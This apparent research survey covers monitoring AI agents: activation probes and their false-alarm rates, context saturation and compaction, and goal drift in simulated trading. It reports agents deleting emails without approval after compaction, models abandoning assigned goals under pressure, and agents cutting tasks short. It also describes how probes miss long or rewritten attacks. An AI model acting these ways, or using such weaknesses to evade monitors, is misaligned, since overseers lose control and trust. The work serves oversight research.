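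Gao's main monitor for this task, which used only the last token's activations, detected 2 of the 38 cases with the 5% false-alarm budget and 20 with the 10% budget. With the 10% budget, it raised false alarms on 18.7% of the harmless cases. Chance alone would produce such an overrun less than 0.2% of the time, so the test cases probably differed systematically from the calibration cases. The experiment used one 7-billion-parameter model and one type of attack, so it doesn't show how often such monitors fail in general.

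The browser agent had a simpler problem. To certify a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ with 95% confidence, the number of independent harmless cases must be at least

$$m \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

A 5% false-alarm budget requires 59 harmless cases, and a 10% budget requires 29. Gao had 23, so the monitor could not raise any alarms. The 0.1% rate in the 10,000-step example would require nearly 3,000 harmless cases, and steps from the same session would not count as independent.

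The unit used to count false alarms also matters for the people who answer them. With a 1% false-alarm rate per step, a harmless session of 100 steps has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent, but only a 1% chance if they always occur together. Gao argues that the per-step rate alone therefore can't determine the per-session rate, so a developer has to measure false alarms per session or per task, whichever a person will review.

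Training a probe for the highest AUROC can make it a worse alarm. When Gao instead trained the refusal probe to do well at false-alarm rates below 10%, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget its detection rate rose from 78% to 81% and it raised fewer false alarms. The result was exploratory, and a similar attempt for the 5% budget reduced detection.

### When the data or the model changes

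Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their simplest linear probe missed 13.7% of short attacks. When they hid attacks in prompts of mostly ordinary code, typically hundreds of thousands of tokens long, the probe missed 99.1%. The probe averages its score over all tokens, so a 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt gets only 1/9,000 of the weight.

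A probe that instead kept the highest average over any ten-token stretch missed 3.0% of the long attacks, even though its training data contained no long prompts. So the activations still held the signal, and the linear probe failed mostly because of how it combined the scores. The improved probe still missed 42% of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, about twice as many as a language model that read the text.

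Probes also vary in how well they transfer to new subjects. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), probes trained on synthetic conversations still averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on varied real-world data. Sadhu and colleagues' probes fell to about chance when trained on safety datasets and tested on regulatory ones, or the reverse. Thresholds transferred even less well than directions, and using one threshold across subjects pushed false alarm rates as high as 77% to 94%.

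A probe can transfer poorly to new data even when the model's activations still contain the signal. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* describes deception probes for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. When the probes were limited to a few of the main directions in which the training activations varied, they performed nearly as well on new data as probes trained on that data. The unrestricted probes had presumably also fitted details specific to their training set.

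Changes to the model can also make a probe less reliable. Duan trained probes on two open-weight models, updated the models, and tested the old probes on them. Compressing the weights to save memory lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests. Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on new examples, lowered it that much in 43% to 54% of tests. Probes for private information were affected most and probes for refusals least.

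Duan recovered most of the lost accuracy by retraining the probes on the updated models, which suggests that fine-tuning had moved the signal without destroying it. In a follow-up test, realigning the new activations with the old ones repaired all 111 damaged probes without new labels. A monitor that relies on a probe therefore needs to know when the provider fine-tunes the model.

### Probes in production

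Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) write that linear probes are starting to be used in production, but they consider more advanced methods of reading a model's internals too immature for broad safety-critical use. Their report, *Loss of Oversight*, was written for the UK AI Security Institute and is based partly on interviews with 25 experts.

Probes are attractive mainly because they add little computation. The model already produces the activations that a probe reads, whereas a second language model has to process the whole text again. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes need less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a language-model monitor with similar accuracy. Google drew on their findings when it deployed probes in Gemini to guard against cyberattack requests.

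To choose a threshold, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. They weighted a false alarm on a legitimate security question less than half as heavily as a missed attack.

A probe can flag cases and leave the final decision to a slower, more accurate reader. In the 10,000-step example, that reader could check only the 109 flagged steps, about 1% of the work of reading them all. Kramár and colleagues sent Gemini 2.5 Flash only the prompts on which the probe's score was inconclusive. Together, the two made slightly fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

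Anthropic used a similar design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). A linear probe screened every exchange for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and suspicious exchanges went to a second stage that combined a probe with a separate classifier. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. That rate is low enough for the alarms to be useful even when real attacks are rare.

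Companies also move the threshold as the stakes change. Anthropic set the cybersecurity classifiers for its 2026 model Claude Fable 5 to block more borderline requests than before, accepting more false alarms on harmless work. Anthropic doesn't describe those classifiers as probes, but a probe's threshold involves the same trade-off.

Google's and Anthropic's probes are trained to detect dangerous requests and answers, which a sufficiently careful reader could find in the text. They have shown that reading activations takes little enough compute to do at scale. But a probe for an agent's confusion or drifting goal would need its own labeled examples, which are much harder to get than examples of people asking for malware.

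## Context saturation

An agent's context is saturated when it is so full or cluttered that the agent no longer uses it well. Saturation involves three quantities: how full the window is, how much of its content the model still uses, and how far the agent's performance has fallen. These can change independently. An agent may fill 80% of its window with a manual it doesn't need and still work as well as before. Another may lose count of its steps while most of its window is empty. A monitor can measure, or at least estimate, how full the window is, but it has to infer the other two quantities.

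### Counting tokens

According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, everything in a request counts toward the context window, including the system prompt, tool definitions, messages, tool results and images. The model's reasoning counts too. Most of the company's current models have a window of one million tokens, and older ones have 200,000.

Suppose an agent has a 200,000-token window, and a monitor has counted 120,000 tokens of messages and tool results. The monitor concludes that the window is 60% full. But the agent also has a 15,000-token system prompt that the monitor can't see, and the model has produced 20,000 tokens of hidden reasoning. If the service has deleted all of that reasoning, the context holds 135,000 tokens and the window is 67.5% full. If the service has kept it all, the context holds 155,000 tokens and the window is 77.5% full.

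A monitor can often narrow this range if it has the model's name. Anthropic keeps earlier reasoning in the conversation by default for newer models, such as Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, but removes it for older ones.

The provider's usage report helps more, because it counts text that the monitor can't read. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that hidden reasoning takes up space in the window and that the report gives its exact length. A single response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. If the report on the agent's latest request shows 148,000 input tokens, the window was 74% full when the request arrived.

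The monitor has to read the right fields, though. Anthropic splits the input count into new tokens, tokens written to a cache and tokens read from it. Caching avoids processing the same text twice, but cached text still occupies the window. If 140,000 of the 148,000 tokens came from the cache, a monitor that read only the new-token field would calculate that the window was 4% full. Adding up the fields can also mislead. Anthropic's *Context editing* gives the example of a web search that reports 63,000 new tokens, 270,000 cached ones and 1,400 tokens of output. The total is 334,400, but the cached figure adds up tokens from several internal calls, and the real context may be only 63,000 tokens long.

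Customers also have to trust these reports. *CoIn* (2025) points out that a provider could inflate the number of hidden reasoning tokens because customers can't verify it. Its proposed check detected inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time, but it requires a trusted third party with access to a fingerprint of the hidden tokens.

A monitor can use response times to roughly check the amount of hidden reasoning without the provider's cooperation. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) puts the output speed of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at about 65 tokens per second. At that speed, 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take just over five minutes. If all the agent's model calls so far had taken one minute, the hidden reasoning could be no longer than about 3,900 tokens, and the context window could be at most 69.5% full. The estimate depends on knowing the output speed,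 which varies with server load.

Response time can also hint at the total length of the context. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) notes that each new token takes more computation to generate as the context grows. But a busy server also slows a model down, so slow replies are only weak evidence of a full window.

### What compaction does to the count

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most harnesses compact an agent's history when the context window is 90% to 95% full, usually by having the model write the summary itself. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a history of nearly 100,000 tokens shrinks to between 2,000 and 3,000.

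If this happened to the agent above, its context would hold the 15,000-token system prompt and a summary of perhaps 3,000 tokens, so the window would be 9% full. The monitor's log would still contain 120,000 tokens, so its estimate would remain 60%. That estimate was too low before compaction and would now be more than six times the actual figure.

A sudden drop in the reported input tokens would reveal the compaction. Some services also announce it. OpenAI returns an encrypted item that its documentation describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". xAI's *Advanced API Usage* describes a similar encrypted block with token counts, such as 12,000 tokens in and 800 out. A monitor that stores only the messages is more likely to miss the clearing of old tool results, which Anthropic offers as an option, because the number of cleared tokens appears in a separate field of the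 response. The service removes the results before the text reaches the model, while the customer's copy of the conversation stays complete.

None of these notices shows the monitor which instructions the agent has lost. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to delete any until told to. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had left out the instruction to wait. Repeating that instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13.

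Wang and colleagues then inserted instructions of this kind into long conversations and compacted them with several methods. On average, only 17% of the instructions survived. On one dataset, about 90% survived in 10,000-token conversations, but far fewer survived in 100,000-token ones. Storing the instructions separately and adding them back after compaction raised survival above 90%. A monitor with the full log could also add them back, since it still has the instructions that the agent has lost.

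Compaction can lose facts as well as instructions. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that later questions would only be about whether a given item was on the list. After compaction, the answers were close to random guesses. This is an unusually harsh test, because a good prose summary can't contain 15,000 arbitrary items.

### Does a full window predict decline?

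Tirmazi and colleagues distinguish a model's hard limit from its effective context window, the length beyond which its reasoning becomes unacceptably poor. If the effective window were always the same share of the hard limit, a monitor could predict when reasoning would decline just from how full the context is.

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of context length by padding tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of other text. The tasks came from AgentHarm, a benchmark in which agents use simulated tools to carry out harmful and harmless multi-step tasks. The paper used the easiest versions, which include detailed instructions. With random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's score dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and reached zero at 200,000.

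Since the tasks stayed the same, extra steps can't explain these losses. Grok 4 Fast collapsed when its two-million-token window was at most about 5% full, so the percentage of the window in use would have been a poor warning sign. GPT-4.1-nano did best when the padding was fiction and worst when it described other tasks. Both models declined more slowly when the padding came before the task. A third model, DeepSeek-V3.1, lost only about ten points with 200,000 tokens of padding, but the paper lists its window as 128,000 tokens, so it is unclear how much of the padding the model received.

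In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) blames the number of dependent steps instead. The study covers 10,664 runs of nine models, mostly older ones such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. In three of its tasks, the models tracked account balances, followed a variable through a series of assignments, or edited a string over 2 to 32 steps. Mittal compared three versions of each task. In the normal version, the model got one instruction per turn and kept the full history. In the compressed version, it kept only recent turns and a short record of the current state. In the third version, it got all the instructions in one message.

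Performance fell as the number of steps grew in all three versions, but it fell fastest in the compressed one. Each doubling of the number of steps lowered the log-odds of success by 0.44 in the normal version, which kept the full history, and by 0.69 in the compressed version, which shortened it. After one doubling, an agent that starts with an 80% chance of success would drop to 72% in the normal version and 67% in the compressed one. The single-message version started lower than the normal one and declined at about the same rate.

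Mittal concludes that step count drives the decline and that shortening the context is likely to backfire. The result shows that shortening can do harm, but the compressed version also removed some of the model's own earlier work, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. A task of 32 short instructions also presumably uses far fewer than 100,000 tokens, so the finding doesn't rule out the losses that Hadeliya and colleagues measured.

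More failures on longer tasks don't necessarily mean that an agent is getting worse. If each step succeeds with probability $r$, independently of the others, a task of $H$ steps succeeds with probability

$$P = r^H$$

An agent that gets 98% of steps right will complete 82% of ten-step tasks but only 13% of hundred-step tasks, even if its accuracy per step never declines. To detect a decline, a monitor has to compare the error rate per step early and late in a run. Mittal did this for the longer runs and found that accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. This comparison may still overstate the effect of length, because the models rarely recovered from a mistake, and one early error could make many later answers wrong.

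*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models on hard research questions, letting them search for up to 100 turns. As the searches grew longer, the models increasingly gave up or gave a wrong answer that they had marked as uncertain, long before their context windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens were full. On one benchmark, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's runs ended in one of these two ways. Telling the model to keep searching barely changed that figure. Summarizing the history every 32,000 tokens cut it to 1.4% and raised accuracy from 33.8% to 49.0%. However, the model then made more than twice as many tool calls, and 41.6% of the runs ended without any answer.

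Xia and colleagues also had a language model label each step in which the agent was making no progress. These two kinds of failure were generally more common in searches with more such steps, when length was similar, and in longer searches, when the share of such steps was similar. This suggests that length and failed attempts both matter, but the researchers didn't assign either at random, and hard questions tend to produce more of both.

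Salle and colleagues mostly found no effect with stronger agents and longer tasks. They had agents reproduce research papers, rebuild software and train small models, and varied the threshold for compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The threshold made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a window of 400,000, scored 0.38 on reproducing papers at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 and above, but its scores on rebuilding software stayed about the same. The samples were small, with three papers, two programs and two runs per setting.

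These results are easier to reconcile if the effect of shortening depends on which text it removes. The search agents lost mainly a record of dead ends, and they did better without it. Mittal's models lost some of the working that their next step depended on. The coding agents could reread their files, so losing the conversation did them little harm. But the first summary still dropped about one of the three rules against cheating in the software task, because the rules existed only in the conversation.

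*Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a small model summarized its work on competition mathematics at fixed intervals, 1,486 wrong answers became right and 1,009 right answers became wrong. Giving the model a checklist for when to summarize, such as after finishing part of the problem, raised its accuracy from 41.4% to 45.5%.

Differences between the models and tasks may also explain some of the disagreement. Settling it would take an experiment that used the same agents and separately varied length, step count and the usefulness of the removed text. For now, a monitor should give little weight to the percentage of the window in use. The length in tokens, the number of dependent steps, the share of failed attempts and any recent compaction are likely to be more informative, and a monitor can estimate each from outside.

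### Outward signs and their other causes

An agent that is losing track of its context may repeat failed attempts, forget files it has read, lose count or stop early, but each of these has other common causes.

| Sign | Another possible cause | What a monitor can check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent repeats the same action | A tool is unreliable, or the agent is waiting for a job to finish | Whether the tool's results change between attempts |
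| It rereads a file | Compaction removed the file, or another program changed it | Whether input tokens fell before the rereading, and whether the file is the same |
| It loses count | The model is copying an old mistake | Where the first wrong number appears |
| It stops early | The agent received a notice that space was running out | The budget notices in its input, and the true token count |

A model can lose count while its context window is still mostly empty. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, process 400 records one at a time. For each record, the model wrote a running count, copied a code, added two numbers and flagged any code it had seen before. Over 20 runs, it never got the count wrong. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs, while its sums stayed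 about as accurate as before. At step 100, the typical prompt was about 6,700 tokens with the irrelevant text and 5,900 without it, in a window of about 41,000.

A wrong count also tends to persist. Serval changed one number in the model's history by ten, and in all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number. When each later message included the correct count, the model recovered within two steps. A wrong count late in a transcript may therefore come from a single error much earlier.

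One symptom also does not imply the others. After step 200 in the runs without extra text, the model made more mistakes recognising repeated codes, but its count stayed perfect. Serval attributes the extra mistakes partly to codes that had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier, which could occur only late in a run.

Deleting text from a model's context can cause the same symptoms as overfilling it. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes this to a bug in a feature meant to clear old reasoning once when a session had been idle for over an hour. The bug cleared the reasoning on every later turn as well, so the agent kept working without the record of why it had made its earlier choices.

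Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, even with full access to its own systems. Two other changes, a lower default level of reasoning effort and an instruction to keep replies short, had also reduced quality over the same period. A monitor that tracked cached tokens in the traffic might still have noticed the bug, because deleting the reasoning meant that the service could no longer reuse cached text. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast.

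A model may stop a task early because of how much context space it has been told it has. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers at Cognition found Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished when it treated its context window as nearly full, even with plenty of room left. They called this "context anxiety". Sonnet 4.5 is one of only two Claude models that automatically receive updates on their remaining tokens. *Lost in Context* (ICML 2026) attributes the behaviour partly to models misjudging how many tokens a task will take. A monitor that sees an agent rush to finish should therefore check the token count before concluding that the window is full.

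### Internal measures of context use

With access to activations, researchers can examine whether a model is drawing on the text it was given. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, combined two measures. The external context score, or ECS, uses attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier tokens. For each word of the answer, it takes the context tokens that received the most attention, averages their vectors, and calculates how similar the average is to the model's final activations for that word. The parametric knowledge score, or PKS, measures how much the feed-forward parts of each layer, which hold much of what the model learned in training, change its provisional prediction of the next word. The combined score is

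$$\Psi = \mathrm{ECS} - \lambda\,\mathrm{PKS}$$

where $\lambda$ puts the two on the same scale. A high score suggests that the model is relying more on the supplied text than on what it learned in training.

They tested the score on trivia questions, pairing each with a correct passage, an altered version containing a wrong answer, and an unrelated passage. Llama 3 8B got 71% of the questions right with no passage, 89% with the correct one and 36% with the altered one. Averaged over four models, the combined score was higher for the correct passage than for the altered one on 79% of questions. When asked how confident they were, the models reported higher confidence with the correct passage only about 20% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, but the test counted ties as failures, which may partly explain the low figure.

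The gap was much smaller for unrelated passages, at 84% for the internal score and 79% for the better of two ways of asking. A separate language model that read the question and the passage could probably also have spotted an unrelated passage, but the study didn't test one.

*LLM Microscope* is also not yet a detector for saturated agents. The passages were at most about 500 tokens long, and the models had 3 to 8 billion parameters. The test compared two passages for the same question, whereas a monitor of a live agent has only one context. High attention to a passage doesn't mean it was the right passage, so an agent that fixated on an outdated instruction might score well.

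Two papers show more directly that a model can carry information in its activations without using it in its answer. In a task from *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) with about 50 possible answers, a probe on the final layer identified the correct one in 73.9% of the cases where the model had answered wrongly, compared with about 2% for guessing. *When Context Changes* (2026) examined conversations in which a value changes several times. A probe could recover the latest value even though the model sometimes gave an old one.

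As with the Othello board, though, a short program could find the right value in the text. A probe would be more useful in a long session with thousands of facts, when the monitor couldn't identify the relevant one. But a probe trained to read one kind of value couldn't identify it either.

Little work yet uses an agent's activations or attention to predict its decline during a long run. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) uses two internal measurements to diagnose whether a model's long-context failures come more from retrieving information or from reasoning about it. This diagnosis describes a model's general weaknesses but doesn't predict whether a particular agent will start failing in the next 50 steps.

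A direct test would be to record activations partway through many long runs and use them to predict which agents will get worse. Xia and colleagues' labels for lack of progress would be a good text-only baseline, but they rely on written reasoning, and the study left out closed models because their providers usually encrypt that reasoning. A monitor without access to the reasoning could still count tokens, steps and failed tool calls, and a probe trained on activations would have to predict decline better than those counts do.

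## Goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal its user or developer set, even though no one has told it to change goals. Suppose an investment firm tells a trading agent to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. For several quarters the agent buys wind farms and software firms. Then it buys an oil producer, followed by three more, and within a year the portfolio looks like a profit-maximising fund's.

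A monitor that sees the trades can detect that the agent is no longer doing what the firm asked, which may be reason enough to stop it. Concluding that the agent's goal has changed requires more evidence, because the purchases could have several other causes, each of which calls for a different repair.

### Other explanations for the same trades

| Explanation | What happened | What the traffic might show |
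|---|---|---|
| Lost ability | The agent still tries to cut emissions but misreads the data | Mistakes in other work too, such as sums and tool calls |
| Forgotten instruction | The emissions goal has dropped out of the context or no longer affects choices | A compaction shortly before the change |
| Injected instruction | An email or web page told the agent to pursue profit | A sudden change just after the agent read that text |
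| Change of persona | The agent has slipped into another character, such as a ruthless trader | A change of tone, even on unrelated questions |
| Goal drift | The agent gives profit more and more weight | A steady shift in purchases, while the agent can still state its instruction |

An active monitor can test some of these explanations on a copy of the session. Agents sometimes lose the ability to do their job in long runs, so the monitor can ask the copy to rank ten companies by emissions. If the copy ranks them correctly and then buys the dirtiest, it still has that ability. The monitor can also repeat the original instruction. If the purchases return to normal, the agent may have forgotten its goal, but a forceful reminder might also restrain an agent whose goal had drifted.

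Forgetting can take two forms. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) uses "commitment drift" for cases where the intention is missing from later contexts, and "binding drift" for cases where the goal and its object are both present but the model loses the link between them. A monitor with the agent's full context can search the text to check whether an instruction is missing, but that search can't detect a lost link because the goal and its object both still appear in the text.

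There is no sharp line between injected instructions and ordinary pressure. An email ordering the agent to buy oil shares is an injected instruction, while one from a pension fund complaining about poor returns only gives the agent a reason to buy them. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) treats detecting injected tasks and studying drift without an attacker as separate lines of research. An agent that had secretly favoured profit all along could also make the same trades.

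### Scoring drift from what the agent buys

The trading example comes from Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. They put four models in charge of a simulated fund and gave each a goal in the system prompt, either to minimise emissions or to maximise profit. Every available stock served one goal at the expense of the other. The models also received news articles and emails favouring the competing goal, but never a direct instruction to change goals.

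Arike and colleagues scored drift through action by comparing each run with a baseline run without pressure:

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

Here $\phi$ is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in stocks suited to its goal, in the baseline run ($b$) and the evaluation run ($e$). If an agent puts 90% of its budget into low-emission stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.3.

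Some agents also had to switch goals partway through. The system prompt told them to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then to cut emissions, which included selling the high-emission stocks they had bought. For these runs there was a score for drift through inaction:

$$GD_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\ \psi_e - \psi_b)$$

where $\psi$ is the share of the final portfolio still in stocks suited to the temporary goal.

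All four models drifted under pressure when the goal was stated plainly. Their action scores were 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions and 0.51 to 0.93 when it was to make a profit. Telling them that this was their "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift. The models had more trouble switching from one goal to another, even with the stronger wording. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs. It failed to sell a few of the old ones only in the hardest condition, after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens.

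Drift through inaction was generally larger than drift through action. After the switch, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost entirely the right stocks but sold fewer and fewer of the old ones as the profit phase got longer. That looks more like an unfinished job than a new goal. But when asked at the end of a run what their goal was, the models with the highest drift scores named the wrong one most often.

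To look for causes of drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. In most cases drift fell sharply, so length alone doesn't explain it. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's side of the profit phase with random strings, and drift grew with the number of such examples. They concluded that models tend to copy the behaviour in their context, though most of the correlations supporting this conclusion were not statistically significant.

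The random-string experiment also shows that the drift score can't separate goal drift from lost ability. An agent that copied the strings would call no tools and buy nothing, so it would get the highest possible drift score without having adopted any goal.

### Newer models and inherited drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the trading simulation with newer models, the latest from late 2025. They scored the current portfolio instead of cumulative purchases, so that an agent could recover from a lapse. They also told the agents explicitly that the whole budget, including existing holdings, had to serve the goal. When the goal was profit and the agents faced 30 quarters of pressure to protect the environment, every model except the older GPT-4o mini stayed at or near zero drift.

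The researchers then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and usually made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally identified the right goal but struggled to bring the portfolio back in line with it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. All the takeovers started from this one run, so the differences between models may partly reflect its details.

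When the goal had switched after 32 quarters in the earlier run, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered within ten quarters. The others spent new money correctly but kept their old stocks. Unclear instructions may cause part of this kind of failure. In a separate comparison, GPT-5 mini failed to follow its goal fully when the prompt didn't mention existing holdings, but followed it consistently when the prompt did.

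A monitor could spot the risk of inherited drift without access to the model's internals, because the context contains a record of purchases that contradict the goal. Another test by Menon and colleagues would be much harder to interpret from outside. After 15 quarters of profit-seeking, they changed the goal in the system prompt to cutting emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. A monitor that couldn't see the system prompt would have seen steady behaviour, although the agent was now working against its instructions.

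In another test, a user message openly contradicted the system prompt by asking for low emissions instead of profit. The two GPT-5 models followed the system prompt in every run. The Gemini models and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user, even though they had resisted 30 quarters of indirect pressure. Qwen3-235B did better on this test than the Gemini and Claude models but was more prone to inherit drift. Obeying a new instruction and giving way to pressure therefore seem to be different weaknesses that need separate tests.

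Results also vary between settings. In a simulated emergency room, where the agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, most models recovered fully after taking over from a drifting agent. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) studied drift in programming tasks with a constraint in the system prompt. It found much stronger drift in one direction than the other, and lists pressure, accumulated context and conflict with the model's own values as likely factors.

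### Why the trades don't settle the goal

All these scores measure behaviour. To infer a goal from behaviour, an observer also needs to know what the agent believes. Suppose the agent is choosing between company A, which offers a higher return, and company B. It gives profit a weight of $w$ and emissions a weight of $1-w$, and it thinks that A is the cleaner company with probability $q$. Let A's higher return be worth 1, and let the difference in emissions be worth +1 if A is cleaner and −1 if it is dirtier. The agent's preference for A is then

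$$w + (1-w)(2q-1)$$

An agent that cares only about emissions ($w=0$) but thinks A is 60% likely to be cleaner has a preference of 0.2. An agent that knows A is dirtier ($q=0$) but gives profit a weight of 0.6 also has a preference of 0.2. If purchases depend on the size of this preference, the two agents will buy A equally often, however long the monitor watches.

A verified emissions report would separate the mistaken agent from the profit-seeking one, since the first should stop buying A and the second should carry on. But this assumes that the agents choose sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that when an observer doesn't know how rational an agent is, watching it in more situations can't settle what it wants. An agent that always picks the best option for profit behaves exactly like one that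 hates profit and always picks the worst option for its own aims. We would reject the second description because of what we assume about agents, since the trades fit both. They also proved that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, so the observer has to add some assumption about how wants lead to actions.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assumed that a model of the world guides the agent's behaviour, and still found limits on how well past behaviour can predict what the agent will do in a new environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025), however, shows that if an agent can achieve a wide range of goals that take many steps, an algorithm can recover an accurate model of its environment from its choices. This requires the observer to set the agent many goals and see what it does, and a passive monitor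 can't set goals.

A probe might offer another way out. If it could read $q$ from the trading agent's activations, the purchases would reveal $w$.

### Estimating beliefs and preferences separately

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this combination in a much simpler world. gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model, moved through a 9×9 text grid, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal square. Probes on the activations estimated where the model believed it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The researchers inferred its preferences with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the values that would make an agent's observed choices most likely.

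They then measured the belief-action gap, which is how far each move fell short of the best move given the model's estimated beliefs and preferences. Suppose the model's estimated beliefs give an 80% chance that the goal is to its right and a 20% chance that it is to its left, and a move toward the goal is worth 1 and a move away is worth 0. Moving right has an expected value of 0.8 and moving left 0.2, so if the model moves left, the gap is 0.6. Certainty about the goal's location would raise the expected value of the best move from 0.8 to 1, a further gain of 0.2.

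Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to choose before reasoning and 0.268 when it reasoned first. The probe decoded the model's location correctly 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. Reasoning seemed to make the model's moves more consistent with its preferences without giving it a clearer representation of its location.

The estimate of preferences is the weak point. In unfamiliar states, the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. A large gap may mean that the model acted against its preferences or that the method failed to find them. As with the Othello board, the text already gave the true position, so the probe could help only by showing where the model was mistaken.

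Okcu and colleagues found a more useful early signal in the output probabilities. They interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning, forced it to choose a direction, and recorded the probability of each direction. The preferred direction typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. When the text also announced a choice, the preference settled before the announcement in 99.87% of cases, typically by 523 tokens. A monitor that can interrupt a copy of the model and read its probabilities could therefore detect a bad move well before it appears in the text.

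Changing the activations had little effect on the choice. Pushing them in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, the same as pushing in a random direction. Like other failed edits, this is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the decoded signal. Adding a sentence in favour of the model's second choice usually changed its preference, even when the model was fairly confident.

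### The useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of the same model, shows how hard it can be to identify a goal even when a model is navigating a grid. Arghal and colleagues compared each move with the moves a shortest-path program would make. The model did worse on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

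They then removed the door and left the key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them. Of its moves that were not on a shortest path, 75% took it closer to the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal doesn't always suppress this association.

The results are not enough to conclude that the model had acquired a goal of collecting keys, because a temporary distraction or a mistaken belief explains them at least as well. Fewer than 3% of the model's moves were off a shortest path, and a random move would go toward any given square, including the key's, roughly half the time. The model also picked up the key automatically when it entered the key's square, so some pickups may have been accidental. The prompt explained what keys and doors do, so the model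 may sometimes have wrongly believed that it needed the key.

In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal and one of them passed the key. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs, which suggests some attraction to it, though collecting it required no detour. A better test would place the key off the shortest route. If the model walked ten squares out of its way for the key, and kept doing so after being told that there was no door, a goal of getting the key would become the more natural explanation. This test needs control of the grid but no access to activations.

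Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to decode the model's map of the grid. The probes labeled each square as a wall, an open square, the agent or the goal, but had no label for keys. A probe with a hidden layer classified about 70% of squares correctly, and a linear probe did much worse. The decoded positions of the agent and the goal were blurred but usually within two squares of the actual positions.

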